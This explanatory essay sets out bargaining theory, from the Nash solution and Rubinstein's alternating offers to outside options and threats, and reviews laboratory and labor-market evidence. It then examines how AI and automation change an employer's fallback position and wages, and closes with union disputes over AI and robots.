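# Bargaining power and who gets the wealth that AI produces

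## What decides how two parties split a gain?

Bargaining theory, a branch of economics and game theory, studies how parties divide what they gain by cooperating. Economists apply it to wages, house sales, lawsuits, trade treaties and marriages. In each case, both sides do better with some deal than with none, but they want different deals. The theory matters for artificial intelligence because most people depend on such bargains. Owners of farms and factories have needed workers, and governments have needed taxpayers, soldiers and votes. If AI systems did most of the work, they could make a country far richer but also change what its people can ask for. How much people would still get depends on what each side could have without the other.

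Suppose one owner holds all the land and machines in a small country, and the people do all the work. Together they produce 100 a year. Without a deal, the owner gets 20 a year and the people get 10 from gardens and odd jobs. These amounts are their *disagreement payoffs*, which they get while no agreement is in force. The pair of payoffs, 20 and 10, is the *threat point*. The *joint gain* is what the parties produce together minus the sum of their disagreement payoffs, which here is 100 − 30 = 70.

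Neither side will sign a deal that leaves it worse off than no deal. That puts the people's income anywhere between 10 and 80, which is not much of a prediction. For years economists left the rest to a vague notion of "bargaining ability", as Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, recount. The mathematician John Nash narrowed the range to a single point. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, imagined two bargainers who are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences, and worked out what each should expect. Where they can pay each other in money, and an extra unit of money is worth about the same to them at any level of income, each gets its own disagreement payoff plus half the joint gain:

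- owner: 20 + ½ × 70 = 55
- people: 10 + ½ × 70 = 45

The people get 10 less than the owner because they would have 10 less than the owner if the talks failed. If one party's disagreement payoff rises by one unit, that party gets half a unit more from the deal and the other gets half a unit less.

### Where the half comes from

An equal split of the joint gain is a special case of the *Nash bargaining solution*, the split that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over their disagreement payoffs. If two parties are dividing 100 and would get 20 and 10 without a deal, a split of 55 and 45 gives each a gain of 35, for a product of 1,225. The product falls to 1,200 (40 × 30) at 60 and 40, and to 1,000 (50 × 20) at 70 and 30.

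A product looks like an odd thing to maximize, and Nash did not start from it. He started from four conditions, or axioms, that a sensible solution ought to meet, and proved that only the product rule meets them all:

- Efficiency: the parties do not settle on a deal if some other deal would make both of them better off.
- Symmetry: if the situation looks the same from both sides, both gain the same. This is where equal bargaining skill comes in.
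- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the parties would agree on a certain deal, and some of the deals they passed over become impossible, they still agree on it.
- Scale invariance: the deal does not depend on the units in which anyone measures satisfaction.

The gains in the product are gains in utility, a number for how strongly a person wants an outcome. An observer could work out this number from the gambles that person would take. Like temperature, utility has no natural unit, so the last axiom requires that doubling all of one party's utilities leave the deal unchanged.

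The proof starts with the deal that has the largest product, with units chosen so that each party gains 1 from it. No available deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, the parties could agree on a lottery between that deal and the one at (1, 1), and with the right odds the lottery would have a product above 1, which is impossible because 1 is the largest product available. So every available deal fits inside a larger, symmetric set of deals whose gains add up to at most 2. In that larger set, the solution must be (1, 1) by efficiency and symmetry. By independence, it is still (1, 1) when the added deals are removed.

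Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of four axioms yields a different unique solution. Their rule gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. In the example, both parties could have gained at most 70, so this rule gives the same split as Nash's, 55 and 45. The two rules can give different splits when satisfaction does not rise in proportion to money.

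Satisfaction often does not rise in step with income. Suppose the owner's does, but the people's rises with the square root of their income, as it might for someone poor who dreads ending up with nothing. The Nash product is then largest when the owner gets 60 and the people get 40. The people's fear of losing the deal costs them 5 a year. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, explains that the party that minds risk more is keener to avoid a breakdown, and the other party can exploit this.

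An economist who thinks one side is simply the stronger bargainer drops the symmetry axiom and adds weights. *On the Misuse of the Nash Bargaining Solution in Law and Economics* (Wickelgren, 2004) describes a version in which one party gets a fraction α (alpha) of the joint gain, from zero to one, and the other party gets the rest. If the owner's α is 0.8, the owner gets 20 + 0.8 × 70 = 76 and the people get 24. The weights are convenient, but unless something explains their size, they only restate the old idea of "bargaining ability" in new notation.

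### When the total grows

If output rises from 100 to 1,000 a year while the disagreement payoffs stay at 20 and 10, the joint gain rises to 970. With equal weights, the owner gets 505 and the people get 495.

The total matters in bargaining as well as leverage, because leverage can grow along with the total. *Leverage* means the ability to make another party worse off by refusing to cooperate or by doing harm. When output was 100, the people could cost the owner 35 a year by refusing to work (the difference between 55 and 20). At 1,000 they can cost the owner 485 a year, which is 450 more.

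All of this assumes that the growth needs both parties. Without the people, the owner would still have only 20. If AI let the owner produce most of the 1,000 alone, the owner's number in the formula would have to be much higher than 20.

Unequal weights reduce the people's share of the growth but do not eliminate it. If the owner's α is 0.8, the people get 10 + 0.2 × 970 = 204, more than eight times the 24 they had before. With equal weights and square-root satisfaction, they get about 367. The slogan holds only if the people's weight is zero, in which case they stay at 10 however rich the country becomes.

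### Patience

Nash's axioms describe the result of bargaining but not the haggling, which the economist Ariel Rubinstein modeled in 1982. Two parties take turns proposing how to split a fixed sum. The party that hears a proposal either accepts it, which ends the game, or refuses and makes its own proposal one period later. There is no final round. Each party would rather have its money now than later, and this is the only pressure to agree. In the model, a sum one period away is worth a fraction δ (delta) of the same sum today.

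The proposer has to offer the other party only as much as that party could get by refusing. A party that refuses becomes the proposer one period later, so if a proposer can expect a share x, the responder must get δx. The two shares add up to the whole, so x + δx = 1 and x = 1/(1 + δ). With a δ of 0.9, the proposer gets 52.6 out of 100 and the responder 47.4. With a δ of 0.99, they get 50.3 and 49.7. When the parties can answer each other quickly, little is lost between offers, so δ is close to 1 and it hardly matters who proposes first. Rubinstein proved that this is the only outcome if we rule out threats that a party would not want to carry out. The parties also agree immediately, since both can predict how further bargaining would end.

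Suppose next that the owner and the people go on receiving their 20 and 10 while they haggle. Delay then costs them only the joint gain, so they are dividing only the 70, and quick offers again lead to 55 and 45. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) showed more generally that alternating offers approach the Nash bargaining solution as the pressure to settle becomes negligible, whether that pressure comes from impatience or from a risk that the talks will collapse. However, one has to pick the right threat point, which in a wage dispute is what each side takes in during the strike, according to the 1989 survey by Binmore and colleagues.

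The two sides' patience also provides a basis for the weight α. When offers come quickly, the owner's share of the joint gain equals the people's discount rate divided by the sum of both rates. If the people discount the future at 15% a year and the owner at 5%, the owner gets three quarters of the 70, which leaves the owner with 72.5 and the people with 27.5 from the same output and threat point. Muthoo concludes that poverty weakens a bargainer, because a poor party is usually in more of a hurry. A strike fund lets a union wait longer, and a full warehouse does the same for a firm. Muthoo gives the example of Margaret Thatcher, who had Britain's Coal Board stockpile a year's worth of coal before it confronted the miners' union.

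The model's prediction is more sensitive to its assumptions than the simple formula suggests. If each round of delay costs a party a fixed sum, instead of a fraction of what it stands to get, then the party with the lower cost takes everything when it makes the first offer, even if the two costs are almost equal. With three parties, the model may no longer predict a single division. Binmore and colleagues describe a three-player game, devised by the economist Avner Shaked, in which moderately patient players can end up with any division. The example of the owner and the people avoids this problem by assuming that millions of people can bargain as one party.

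### Leaving the table

The 20 and the 10 are the parties' incomes while they negotiate. An *outside option* is what a party gets if it leaves the negotiation for good and turns to someone or something else. Outside options affect the split very differently from incomes during the talks.

If an owner and a people are splitting 100, are equally patient, and earn nothing during delay, they agree on 50 each. Giving the people an outside option worth 30, such as emigrating, doesn't change the split, because the owner knows they would rather take 50 than leave for 30. If the outside option is worth 60, they would leave rather than accept 50, so the owner has to match it but has no reason to offer more. The people get 60 and the owner gets 40. Using the same two figures as disagreement payoffs in the formula would give the people 65 instead of 50, and 80 instead of 60.

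Economists have often mistaken an outside option, which a party gets only by ending the negotiation, for a disagreement payoff, which it gets while the negotiation continues. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An Outside Option Experiment*, called this practice naive and tested it in the laboratory. Wickelgren found the same mistake in legal scholarship. His main example is a simplified version of an Oklahoma mining case, in which a miner has promised to put the topsoil back on a farmer's land. The work would cost the miner $30,000 and is worth $8,000 to the farmer, so if a court orders it, they could share a gain of $22,000 by agreeing on a payment instead. Treating the $8,000 as a disagreement payoff would give the farmer that amount plus half the joint gain, or $19,000. But the farmer can have the soil put back only once, and afterwards there is nothing left to negotiate, so the miner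 can offer $8,000 and refuse to pay more. If the court had instead ordered a buyer to keep taking coal from a supplier every month, the supplier would earn its profit while it negotiated. That profit would be a disagreement payoff, and the supplier would get it plus half the joint gain.

The split therefore depends on what the owner's 20 and the people's 10 represent. If they are incomes that each side keeps receiving during the talks, the owner gets 55 and the people get 45. If they are only what each side could get by leaving the talks for good, and neither earns anything in the meantime, both are too small to affect the split, which is 50–50. In the 55–45 case, the people may also have an alternative to making a deal, but it would raise their share only if it were worth more than 45.

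The rule is less reliable when the outside option is itself a negotiation with somebody else. In *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, Abreu and Manea study a seller who can turn to either of two buyers, one of whom values the good more highly. Under the rule, the price should be half the higher value or all of the lower value, whichever is greater. They found that when the players are very patient, rational play is compatible with any price between half the higher value and all of it. They could recover the rule only by adding assumptions about how the players behave after a negotiation fails.

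### Choosing a threat

Nash's 1950 theory takes the threat point as given. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) lets the parties choose it. Each party first makes a binding announcement of what it will do if the talks fail. They then bargain, with the outcome of those announced actions as the threat point.

The formula for the owner's income can be rewritten as half the total plus half the difference between the two disagreement payoffs: 50 + ½ × (20 − 10) = 55. Because the disagreement payoffs affect the split only through their difference, a party can gain by announcing a threat that would hurt itself if carried out, provided that it would hurt the other party more.

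Say that the people can threaten to block the roads, which would cost them 5 and the owner 15. The owner can threaten to fence off the gardens, at a cost of 4 to the owner and 10 to the people. If both happened, the harms would add up. The deals that result are these, with the owner's income first:

| | Owner makes no threat | Owner threatens to fence off the gardens |
|---|---|---|
| People make no threat | 55 / 45 | 58 / 42 |
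| People threaten to block the roads | 50 / 50 | 53 / 47 |

Each side does better by making its threat, whatever the other side does. So both make their threats and settle on 53 and 47, and the roads stay open and the gardens stay unfenced. Because the total is 100 in every case, anything one party gains at this stage by making a threat, the other loses.

This argument's weak point is its assumption that the parties will carry out the threats they announced. Suppose the owner refuses to pay and dares the people to go ahead. Blocking the roads would take them from 10 down to 5, so they won't do it unless they have some further reason, and an owner who can work this out won't pay to prevent it. Serrano (2004), in *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003*, quotes Nash's remark that the theory needs "a sort of umpire who will enforce contracts or commitments." Threats that would also hurt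 the party making them need such an umpire or some substitute, but a plain refusal to cooperate does not, because the owner gets 20 and the people get 10 when nobody signs anything.

Muthoo uses an example to show that an empty threat adds little bargaining power. A corrupt policeman catches a thief with a million dollars and offers to let him go for a bribe. If the two are equally patient, the bribe is half a million dollars however long the prison sentence would be, because the policeman gets nothing if he reports the thief, and the thief knows this.

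Bargainers do find substitutes for the umpire. The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Muthoo quotes, described union leaders who want a wage of $2, expect the company to counter with $1.60, and spend the weeks before the talks persuading their own members that only incompetent negotiators would come back with much less than $2. When talks open, the leaders can't accept $1.60 without losing their positions, and the company knows it. The leaders are stronger because they have less freedom to concede. The method is risky, because if the company has committed itself to $1.60 in the same way, the two sides can't reach a deal. Repeated dealings can also partly replace the umpire. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) analyzed two parties who deal with each other repeatedly and can sign contracts, and found that enforcing threats is much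 less of a problem there than in Nash's single encounter.

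## Do real bargains follow this theory?

Bargainers with better alternatives usually get more, but the gain is often smaller than the theory predicts. In labor markets, the type of alternative also matters. An offer from another firm can raise a worker's pay, while a higher unemployment benefit has almost no effect on it.

### Bargaining in the laboratory

*An Outside Option Experiment* tested whether an outside option acts as a disagreement payoff or as a floor that matters only if it is worth more than the party would get anyway. The floor rule predicted the players' deals better.

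In *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, Kahn and Murnighan (1993) varied the cost of delay, the risk that talks would break down, the second player's outside option, the freedom to walk out, and who went first. Each had two settings, which made 32 versions of the game. The players' behavior largely contradicted the theory. Pairs often wasted part of what they could have had, and players without an outside option asked for more than predicted. Still, players tended to do better in versions where the theory gave them a larger share.

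Under the equal-split formula, adding £1 to one player's disagreement payoff should give that player 50p more and the other player 50p less. Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) tested this in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, using randomly drawn disagreement payoffs that changed from round to round and that both players knew. The players responded only about half as strongly as predicted. Neither practice nor moderately different stakes changed this.

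The format did make a difference. In one version, the players each made one demand simultaneously, and if the demands added up to more than the sum available, both received only their disagreement payoffs. In the other version, they traded offers until time ran out. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, put the response in the earlier experiment at roughly 40% of the predicted level with simultaneous demands and 60% with traded offers.

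### The pull of an equal split

The 2017 paper also describes a new experiment, in which 176 students at the University of Aberdeen bargained in pairs over £10. Before bargaining, each student spent five minutes turning strings of letters into numbers, and every correct string added 15p to that student's disagreement payoff. One student in each pair had longer strings and so usually earned less. In about a quarter of the pairs, the other student earned more than £5, so would have lost money by splitting the £10 equally.

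The table shows how strongly the students responded to their disagreement payoffs, as a percentage of the predicted response.

| | Neither has more than £5 without a deal | One has more than £5 without a deal |
|---|---|---|
| One simultaneous demand each | 27% | 70% |
| Two minutes of open offers | 67% | 82% |

Chance could account for the gap between the 82% and 100%. Equal splits explain much of the pattern. When neither student had more than £5 to fall back on, 54% of the deals in the first format and 42% in the second were equal splits. When one student did, the figures were 5% and 8%.

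One explanation for the weak response is fairness. The 2013 paper showed that concern for the other player's payoff could produce it, and that fear of risk could not. But Anbarci and Feltovich see no reason why people should dislike inequality more in one format than in the other, so they think fairness is at best part of the answer. Another explanation is that a player with a single chance to name a demand has to guess what the other player will name, and half is the obvious guess. Economists call such an answer a *focal point*.

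The same paper describes a 2001 experiment in which the person proposing a split had only two choices. Proposers asked for 85% of the money less often when the other choice was 50% than when it was 45% or 55%. A general dislike of unequal shares would not explain why 50% had such a different effect from 45%.

The students may also have been unsure which kind of alternative they had. Their instructions called the fallback payment an outside option, and in the open format either student could end the talks and take it. Under the floor rule, a payment below £5 should have had no effect, while Nash's formula predicts a full response. The 67% response lies between these two predictions.

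The split also depends on what people think they are sharing. Anbarci and Feltovich expect that players who first received their disagreement payoffs and then bargained over the remainder would divide the remainder equally, which is Nash's result. In the earlier example, an owner and a people who see the whole 100 as shared would tend toward 50 and 50. If they see only the joint gain of 70 as shared, they would tend toward 55 and 45.

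The custom of splitting equally is weak protection against an owner who can do well alone. If AI let an owner produce 600 out of a possible 1,000 without anyone's help, an equal split would leave that owner 100 worse off than no deal, and the Aberdeen students rarely agreed to such splits. But in a 1982 experiment, Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer gave one player in each pair a fallback worth about 80% of the money, and many of those players still accepted half. However, the pairs bargained face to face and had to sign a record of the deal together, which the owners of an AI company would not have to do with the public.

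### Unemployment benefits and wages

Wages are a more demanding test of the theory than a £10 prize. In standard labor market models, a worker's alternative to a job is unemployment, so higher unemployment benefits should raise pay even for people who never claim them.

Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues (2020), in *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment*, measured this effect using four Austrian reforms, in 1976, 1985, 1989 and 2001. Each reform raised unemployment benefits only for workers in certain pay ranges, by as much as 28% in 1985. The researchers compared those workers' pay growth with that of workers in neighboring pay ranges. Austria suits the test because workers who quit can also claim benefits, after 28 days.

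Other studies find that when one firm's output per worker rises by $1, pay there rises by about 10 cents, which suggests that workers have a bargaining weight of about 0.1. In the standard model, the wage is then 10% of what the worker produces plus 90% of the value of the worker's alternative. A worker who leaves a job in Austria spends about 10% of the following years on benefits, so the model predicts that an extra $1 of benefit directly raises today's wage by about 9 cents.

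The worker will spend most of the remaining time in other jobs, and the higher benefit should raise wages there as well. If an extra $1 of benefit raises the wage by $x in total, then x = 0.9 × (0.104 + 0.896x), which gives x = 0.48. Some people spend time out of work without benefits, and allowing for this lowers the prediction to 24 cents. The standard model therefore predicts that pay will rise by 24 to 48 cents.

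The measured effect was about zero. The preferred estimates were −0.7 cents after one year and −1.4 cents after two, and the researchers could rule out a rise of more than about 3 cents.

They checked several ways in which a real effect might have escaped them:

- Employers might be slow to change existing wages, but the pay of new hires did not respond much either.
- Workers might not know what benefit they would get, but a survey indicated that they did.
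- Collective agreements cover about 95% of Austrian workers, but pay in manufacturing averaged over 20% more than the minimums in those agreements, which left room for bargaining.
- Firms might bargain with their whole workforce at once, but pay also responded far less than predicted to the average benefit increase in a firm.

Changing the bargaining weight does not make the model fit the data. With equal weights, as in Nash's original solution, the prediction falls to 9 cents, which is still about three times the largest value consistent with the data. The prediction is near zero only if workers' weight is near 1, which would mean that they capture almost all of any rise in their firm's productivity, but they seem to capture about a tenth.

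### Holding out instead of quitting

Hall and Milgrom (2007), in *The Limited Influence of Unemployment on the Wage Bargain*, had already proposed a reason unemployment might matter so little. Once a worker and an employer have found each other, both would lose by starting the search again, so neither believes the other's threat to leave. But each can credibly refuse an offer and make a new one, which delays agreement. The wage then depends mainly on how much each side loses from delay.

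Hall and Milgrom give the example of General Motors and its union, which both prepare for long disputes. The workers do not seriously consider resigning for good, and the company does not consider replacing them all. If a new law made it more expensive for General Motors to dismiss its workforce during a strike, Hall and Milgrom would expect the wage to stay the same.

In this account, unemployment is usually too poor an outside option to affect the deal. It still has some influence because the job might disappear during negotiations. The more likely that is, the closer this model is to the standard one.

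The explanation suits workers who already have jobs. Someone who asks for a raise keeps earning the old wage during the discussion, so the unemployment benefit doesn't affect the outcome. The explanation is less convincing for people hired out of unemployment. In Hall and Milgrom's model, they keep their income as unemployed job-seekers while they hold out, so a higher benefit should raise their starting pay. But Jäger and colleagues found that their pay also rose much less than the standard model predicts. Some employers may name a wage and refuse to bargain, but models of that practice can also predict that benefits have a large effect on pay.

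This distinction bears on proposals to give people an income as AI takes over their work. The Austrian evidence suggests that a payment people receive only after leaving a job does little to raise the pay of those who stay. An income that continued during a strike would be more like a strike fund, and by Hall and Milgrom's reasoning it should strengthen workers' bargaining position. The Austrian reforms don't test this, because nobody could collect the benefit while still employed.

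### Offers from other firms

Workers often hear about openings from people they used to work with. In *Outside Options, Bargaining, and Wages*, Caldwell and Harmon (2019) used this to separate the effect on wages of having better alternatives from the effect of being a better worker. They used monthly records on employees of Danish companies from 2008 to 2016 to track hiring at the firms where each worker's former colleagues now worked. Two people in the same occupation, even at the same firm, could differ in the openings they were likely to hear about.

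Ten more positions at those firms raised a worker's chance of changing jobs that month by 15%, from a base of about 1%, and raised average earnings by about $50 over the year. That average is small because most workers did not renegotiate. If all the gains went to workers who renegotiated because of the news, their base pay would have risen by about 11%.

Workers who stayed with their employer gained about 20% as much as those who moved. They would have gained nothing if firms never adjusted pay to keep people, and as much as movers if pay always followed the market. So better offers do raise pay inside a firm, but by much less than the simple bargaining formula implies. Under that formula, workers with a bargaining weight of only 0.1 should capture about 90% of any improvement in their alternative.

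The gains also depend on skill. In Caldwell and Harmon's data, the effect on pay was twice as large for professionals as for technicians, and nearly five times as large as for the least skilled group. *Wage Posting or Wage Bargaining?*, a study of people who hold two jobs, shows a similar divide. When pay in the second job rose, workers in the top quarter of the wage distribution got a raise in their main job and were no more likely to leave it. Workers in the bottom quarter got no significant raise and were more likely to quit.

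Bargaining over individual pay is common. *Bargaining and Inequality in the Labor Market* (Caldwell, Haegele and Heining, 2026) surveyed 772 German firms and found that most were willing to negotiate pay with individual workers. It also surveyed nearly 10,000 full-time workers and found that they turn down most outside offers and stay in their jobs, so an offer can affect pay without anyone changing jobs. Differences in the alternatives workers have also help to explain lasting differences in pay. *Outside Options in the Labour Market* (Caldwell and Danieli, 2024) estimated the range of jobs open to each German worker, taking commuting and skills into account, and attributed 20% of the earnings gap between men and women to differences in that range.

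Even one alternative employer can make a large difference. *Outside Options and Labor Supply* (Caldwell and Oehlsen, 2026) combined randomized pay experiments among Uber drivers with a natural experiment in access to a competing platform. Access to the competitor nearly doubled the drivers' responsiveness to Uber's pay. From this, the paper calculates that a profit-seeking firm could hold pay 68% below the value of a driver's work when drivers lack access to the competitor, and about 50% below when they have it. These figures describe the firm's power over pay, not a measured raise.

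If AI reduced hiring across many firms, workers would lose the alternative that does most to raise their pay, an offer from another employer. Caldwell and Harmon estimated that wage growth would fall significantly if employed workers received half as many offers. Skilled workers would lose more of it through weaker bargaining with their current employer, and less skilled workers would lose it mostly through fewer chances to move to a better job.

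### From one worker to a whole society

Most of these studies compare workers who live in the same economy. Jäger and colleagues used their comparison group to remove any effect the benefit reforms had on the whole labor market. This isolates the bargain between a worker and a firm, but it leaves out what happens when everyone's alternatives change together, as they might with AI.

The difference could be large. In the standard model with equal weights, if a worker's output falls by $1 at one firm, pay there falls by 50 cents. If output falls by $1 at every firm, Hall and Milgrom calculate that pay falls by 93 cents, because jobs elsewhere now pay less too. In their own model, pay depends less on conditions elsewhere. Bagga, in a draft paper on firms' market power, cites some evidence that, across the US economy, average real wages move much more closely with the rate at which employed people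 find new jobs than with the rate at which unemployed people find jobs. This fits the Danish results, though a strong economy could be raising both wages and job changes.

A single worker's position is also a poor guide to what a population could achieve by acting together. A firm can usually replace one person who leaves. Replacing a whole population would be much harder, but its members would have to stop work together. None of the laboratory games involved a livelihood, and the Aberdeen students went home with less than £20 on average.

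Societies also differ from pairs of bargainers because they often decide by majority. A research summary from the University of Nottingham's School of Economics describes theory and experiments on groups whose members have different disagreement payoffs. A member with a higher disagreement payoff gets more when everyone must agree, but when a majority is enough, the others may leave that member out because they would have to offer more for that member's vote. A higher disagreement payoff can then leave a member worse off, which cannot happen to either party in Nash's two-person bargain.

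## What happens to pay when an employer can use AI instead?

AI changes what an employer can fall back on if it doesn't reach a deal with a worker, just as unemployment benefits and rival job offers change what the worker can fall back on. Even an AI system that does a job worse than a person may do it well enough to lower that person's pay. How much pay falls depends on whether the employer can use the AI during a dispute or only after the worker has left for good.

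Suppose an employer and a worker produce 100 together, are equally patient and have no income without a deal, so they get 50 each. Then an AI system becomes available that would earn the employer an amount *a* without the worker, after paying for the AI. If the system does work worth 90 and costs 60 to run, *a* is 30. If the running cost drops to 10, *a* rises to 80, even though the system works no better.

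Suppose first that the employer can switch to AI only by ending the negotiation and rebuilding the workplace. Then *a* is an outside option, so it doesn't affect pay unless it is above 50, in which case the worker gets 100 − *a*.

If the AI can also keep the firm running during a strike, it raises the employer's disagreement payoff. The joint gain shrinks to 100 − *a*, and the worker gets half of that, so pay now falls as soon as *a* rises above zero.

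| What AI alone would earn the employer | Pay if AI is only an outside option | Pay if AI also works during a strike |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 | 50 | 40 |
| 40 | 50 | 30 |
| 60 | 40 | 20 |
| 80 | 20 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle column, AI could improve for years without affecting pay, and then each further unit of improvement would lower the worker's pay by one unit. Nobody could predict this drop from past wages.

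Many employers will be somewhere between the two columns. A company might need a year to replace its call center completely, but already have software that could answer some calls during a strike. If the company would earn 20 using the software during a strike and 70 with a full replacement, it gets the larger of 60 (20 plus half of the remaining 80) and 70, which leaves 30 for the worker.

The employer can't cut pay below what the worker could earn elsewhere. If that is 30, the worker will leave when offered less, so the employer switches to AI once *a* passes 70. If AI is only an outside option, pay falls from 50 to 30 before the job disappears.

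*Unions and robots* applies the strike argument to automation in general. During a strike, the employer loses output and the strikers lose income, because strike pay is lower than wages. Machines that keep working reduce the employer's loss but not the strikers'.

### Can the threat alone lower wages?

Leduc and Liu (2024), in *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*, argue that the mere possibility of automating a job weakens workers in wage talks. An earlier draft, Leduc and Liu's *Robots or Workers?* (2020), sets out a model in which this happens in four steps:

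1. At the start of each quarter, a firm with an unfilled job learns what it would cost to automate that job. The cost varies at random.
2. If the cost is low enough, the firm installs a robot and stops looking for a worker.
3. Otherwise it advertises the job. If it finds someone, the two sides bargain over the wage.
4. If it finds nobody, it keeps the vacancy and may automate it in a later quarter.

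A vacancy is worth more to a firm if it might later be able to automate the job cheaply. The firm is left with the vacancy if wage talks fail, so raising its value lowers wages, even for workers who are never replaced by a robot.

In the 2020 version, workers and firms have equal bargaining weights, and an unemployed person receives a quarter of what a worker produces. Each quarter, one job in ten ends and firms fill 71% of their vacancies. A robot produces as much as a worker, but only 2% of its revenue remains as profit after running costs. Leduc and Liu estimated the other values from US data on unemployment, vacancies, wages and productivity from 1985 to 2018. In the fitted model, robots produce 24% of output in the long run.

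Leduc and Liu's model addresses the old puzzle of why wages barely move in a boom, even as vacancies multiply and unemployment falls. The ratio of vacancies to unemployed people fluctuates about 40 times as much as wages do, both in the US data and in the model. In the 2020 draft of *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*, holding automation constant lowered that figure to about 9, a drop of more than three quarters. The estimate is not very stable, since a summary of the 2023 draft reports that removing the threat of automation lowers the figure by 36%.

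The threat of automation also affects wages differently from a simple cut in workers' bargaining weight. When Leduc and Liu held automation constant in their model and halved that weight instead, wages still rose in one type of boom. When automation could change, wages fell slightly in the same type of boom, because firms gain most from robots when business is good and so the threat is greatest then. But the model doesn't predict mass unemployment, because a firm that can fall back on a robot has more reason to create a job, and some of those jobs go to people.

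The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Are Workers Losing to Robots?* (2019) used an early version of the model to study the *labor share*, the part of national income paid to workers. In US business outside farming, it fell from about 63% in 2000 to 56% in 2018. In the model, the 2018 figure would have been about 59.5% if automation had stayed at its long-run average, so automation would explain half of the fall. But this half includes the effect of robots that firms installed, so it overstates the effect of the threat of automation alone.

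The model also treats the vacancy as a disagreement payoff, just as the standard model that failed in Austria treats unemployment. By Hall and Milgrom's reasoning, a vacancy that the firm might one day automate is an outside option, and probably too weak to affect the wage of someone already in the job. AI would then affect that wage mainly if it was nearly good enough to take over the job or could fill in during a dispute.

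### Evidence from jobs at risk

*Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining* (Arnoud, 2019) tests whether the threat of automation lowers pay, using a large US household survey and an existing index of how easily machines could take over each occupation. Pay was lower in occupations at greater risk, and experience in those occupations raised pay by less. According to Leduc and Liu's description of an earlier version of the study, wages in these occupations also grew more slowly after accounting for workers' observable characteristics.

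This comparison cannot rule out other causes. Jobs that machines could do may also have faced more competition from imports or from machines already in use. But Arnoud also found a larger effect in labor markets with more union activity, which fits a bargaining explanation. Workers who have bargained their pay above the going rate have more to lose when the employer's alternative improves.

German evidence suggests that unions can also protect workers from the threat of automation. *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power* (Byambasuren, 2025) compared manufacturing workers' pay with the value an additional worker brought to the plant. The average plant paid 79 cents for each euro of that value. Greater regional exposure to industrial robots increased employers' power over workers in routine jobs, but this effect appeared in parts of East Germany with weaker unions.

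To separate the effect of robots from that of local conditions, Byambasuren used robot adoption in other rich European countries to predict each German region's exposure. This makes the result stronger causal evidence than Arnoud's comparison of occupations. It is less clear that the threat of replacement caused the effect, because exposure depends on robots already installed in the industries present in a region. Some of the effect could come from robots actually replacing workers.

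The two findings about unions are compatible, because a union can win extra pay that automation puts at risk and can also make that pay harder to take away.

### When pay doesn't bend

Some jobs pay workers more than they could earn elsewhere. Economists call the difference a *rent*. It may come from a union contract, a licensing rule, or an employer's decision to pay extra so that people work hard and stay. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2024) argue that firms are especially likely to automate these jobs.

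If a worker earns 135 and could earn 100 elsewhere, a firm saves 15 by installing a machine that does the same work for 120. But the country is 20 worse off, because it has spent 120 to free a worker whose next job produces only 100.

If the worker and the firm could bargain freely, the worker would take a pay cut and keep the job. The worker would rather accept 119 than leave for 100, and the firm would rather pay 119 than 120. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that the premium is fixed, as it might be under a national contract, so the worker loses the job instead.

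They tested the idea on US data from 1980 to 2016. Within groups of demographically similar workers, automation reduced wages most between the 70th and 95th percentiles, where jobs with large rents are likely to be. They also identified such jobs more directly, using pay differences between industries, how much people lost after layoffs, and how rarely people quit. Automation had moved workers out of jobs that paid, on average, about 35% more than the workers' alternatives.

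Lost rents account for about a fifth of the relative fall in pay among the groups most exposed to automation. Across the whole economy, Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute 52% of the rise in wage inequality between groups to automation. Of that, 42 percentage points come from lower demand for workers' labor and 10 from lost rents.

Cost savings from automation raised US productivity by 3% over the whole period, but firms' choice of which jobs to automate canceled 60–90% of that gain. This estimate assumes that wage premiums stay fixed. If workers could accept lower pay to keep their jobs, firms would automate fewer jobs wastefully, but the workers would still lose part of their premium.

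Unions that hold pay firm give employers more reason to replace their members with AI, but accepting lower pay may save the jobs while giving up much of what made them good. Some unions have therefore tried to bargain over the use of AI as well as pay.

### What unions have won

Film and television writers in the Writers Guild of America went on strike for 148 days in 2023. To end the strike, the studios agreed that AI could not count as a writer and that text it produced would not count as source material. The second rule protects writers' pay, because they can earn less for adapting existing material than for creating something new. The studios also agreed not to require writers to use AI, and to tell them when material they were given had been produced by it. The contract made AI much less useful for lowering writers' fees, though it didn't ban its use.

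Dockworkers held a shorter strike in October 2024, when the International Longshoremen's Association stopped loading and unloading ships at ports from Maine to Texas. After three days, employers offered raises of about 62% over six years, and the union went back to work without an agreement on automation. The threat of a second strike remained until January 2025, when the union reached a deal that kept the ban on fully automated equipment and allowed other new technology with protections for union jobs.

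Hyundai workers in South Korea began bargaining over Atlas, a humanoid robot built by Hyundai-owned Boston Dynamics, before it had reached their factories. In January 2026, their union warned that "not a single robot" could enter a workplace without its agreement (The Korea Times, *Hyundai Motor union warns against humanoid robot deployment*, 2026). In June, more than 86% of the union's roughly 40,000 members voted to strike (The Korea Times, 2026).

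Robots were not the union's only issue. It also demanded higher pay and bonuses, and a retirement age of 65 instead of 60 (Huxiu 2026, *第一场“人类大战人形机器人”，发生在汽车工厂*). It wanted fixed monthly pay for some workers too. Robots might reduce overtime long before they eliminated any jobs, and people whose pay depends on their hours would then earn less.

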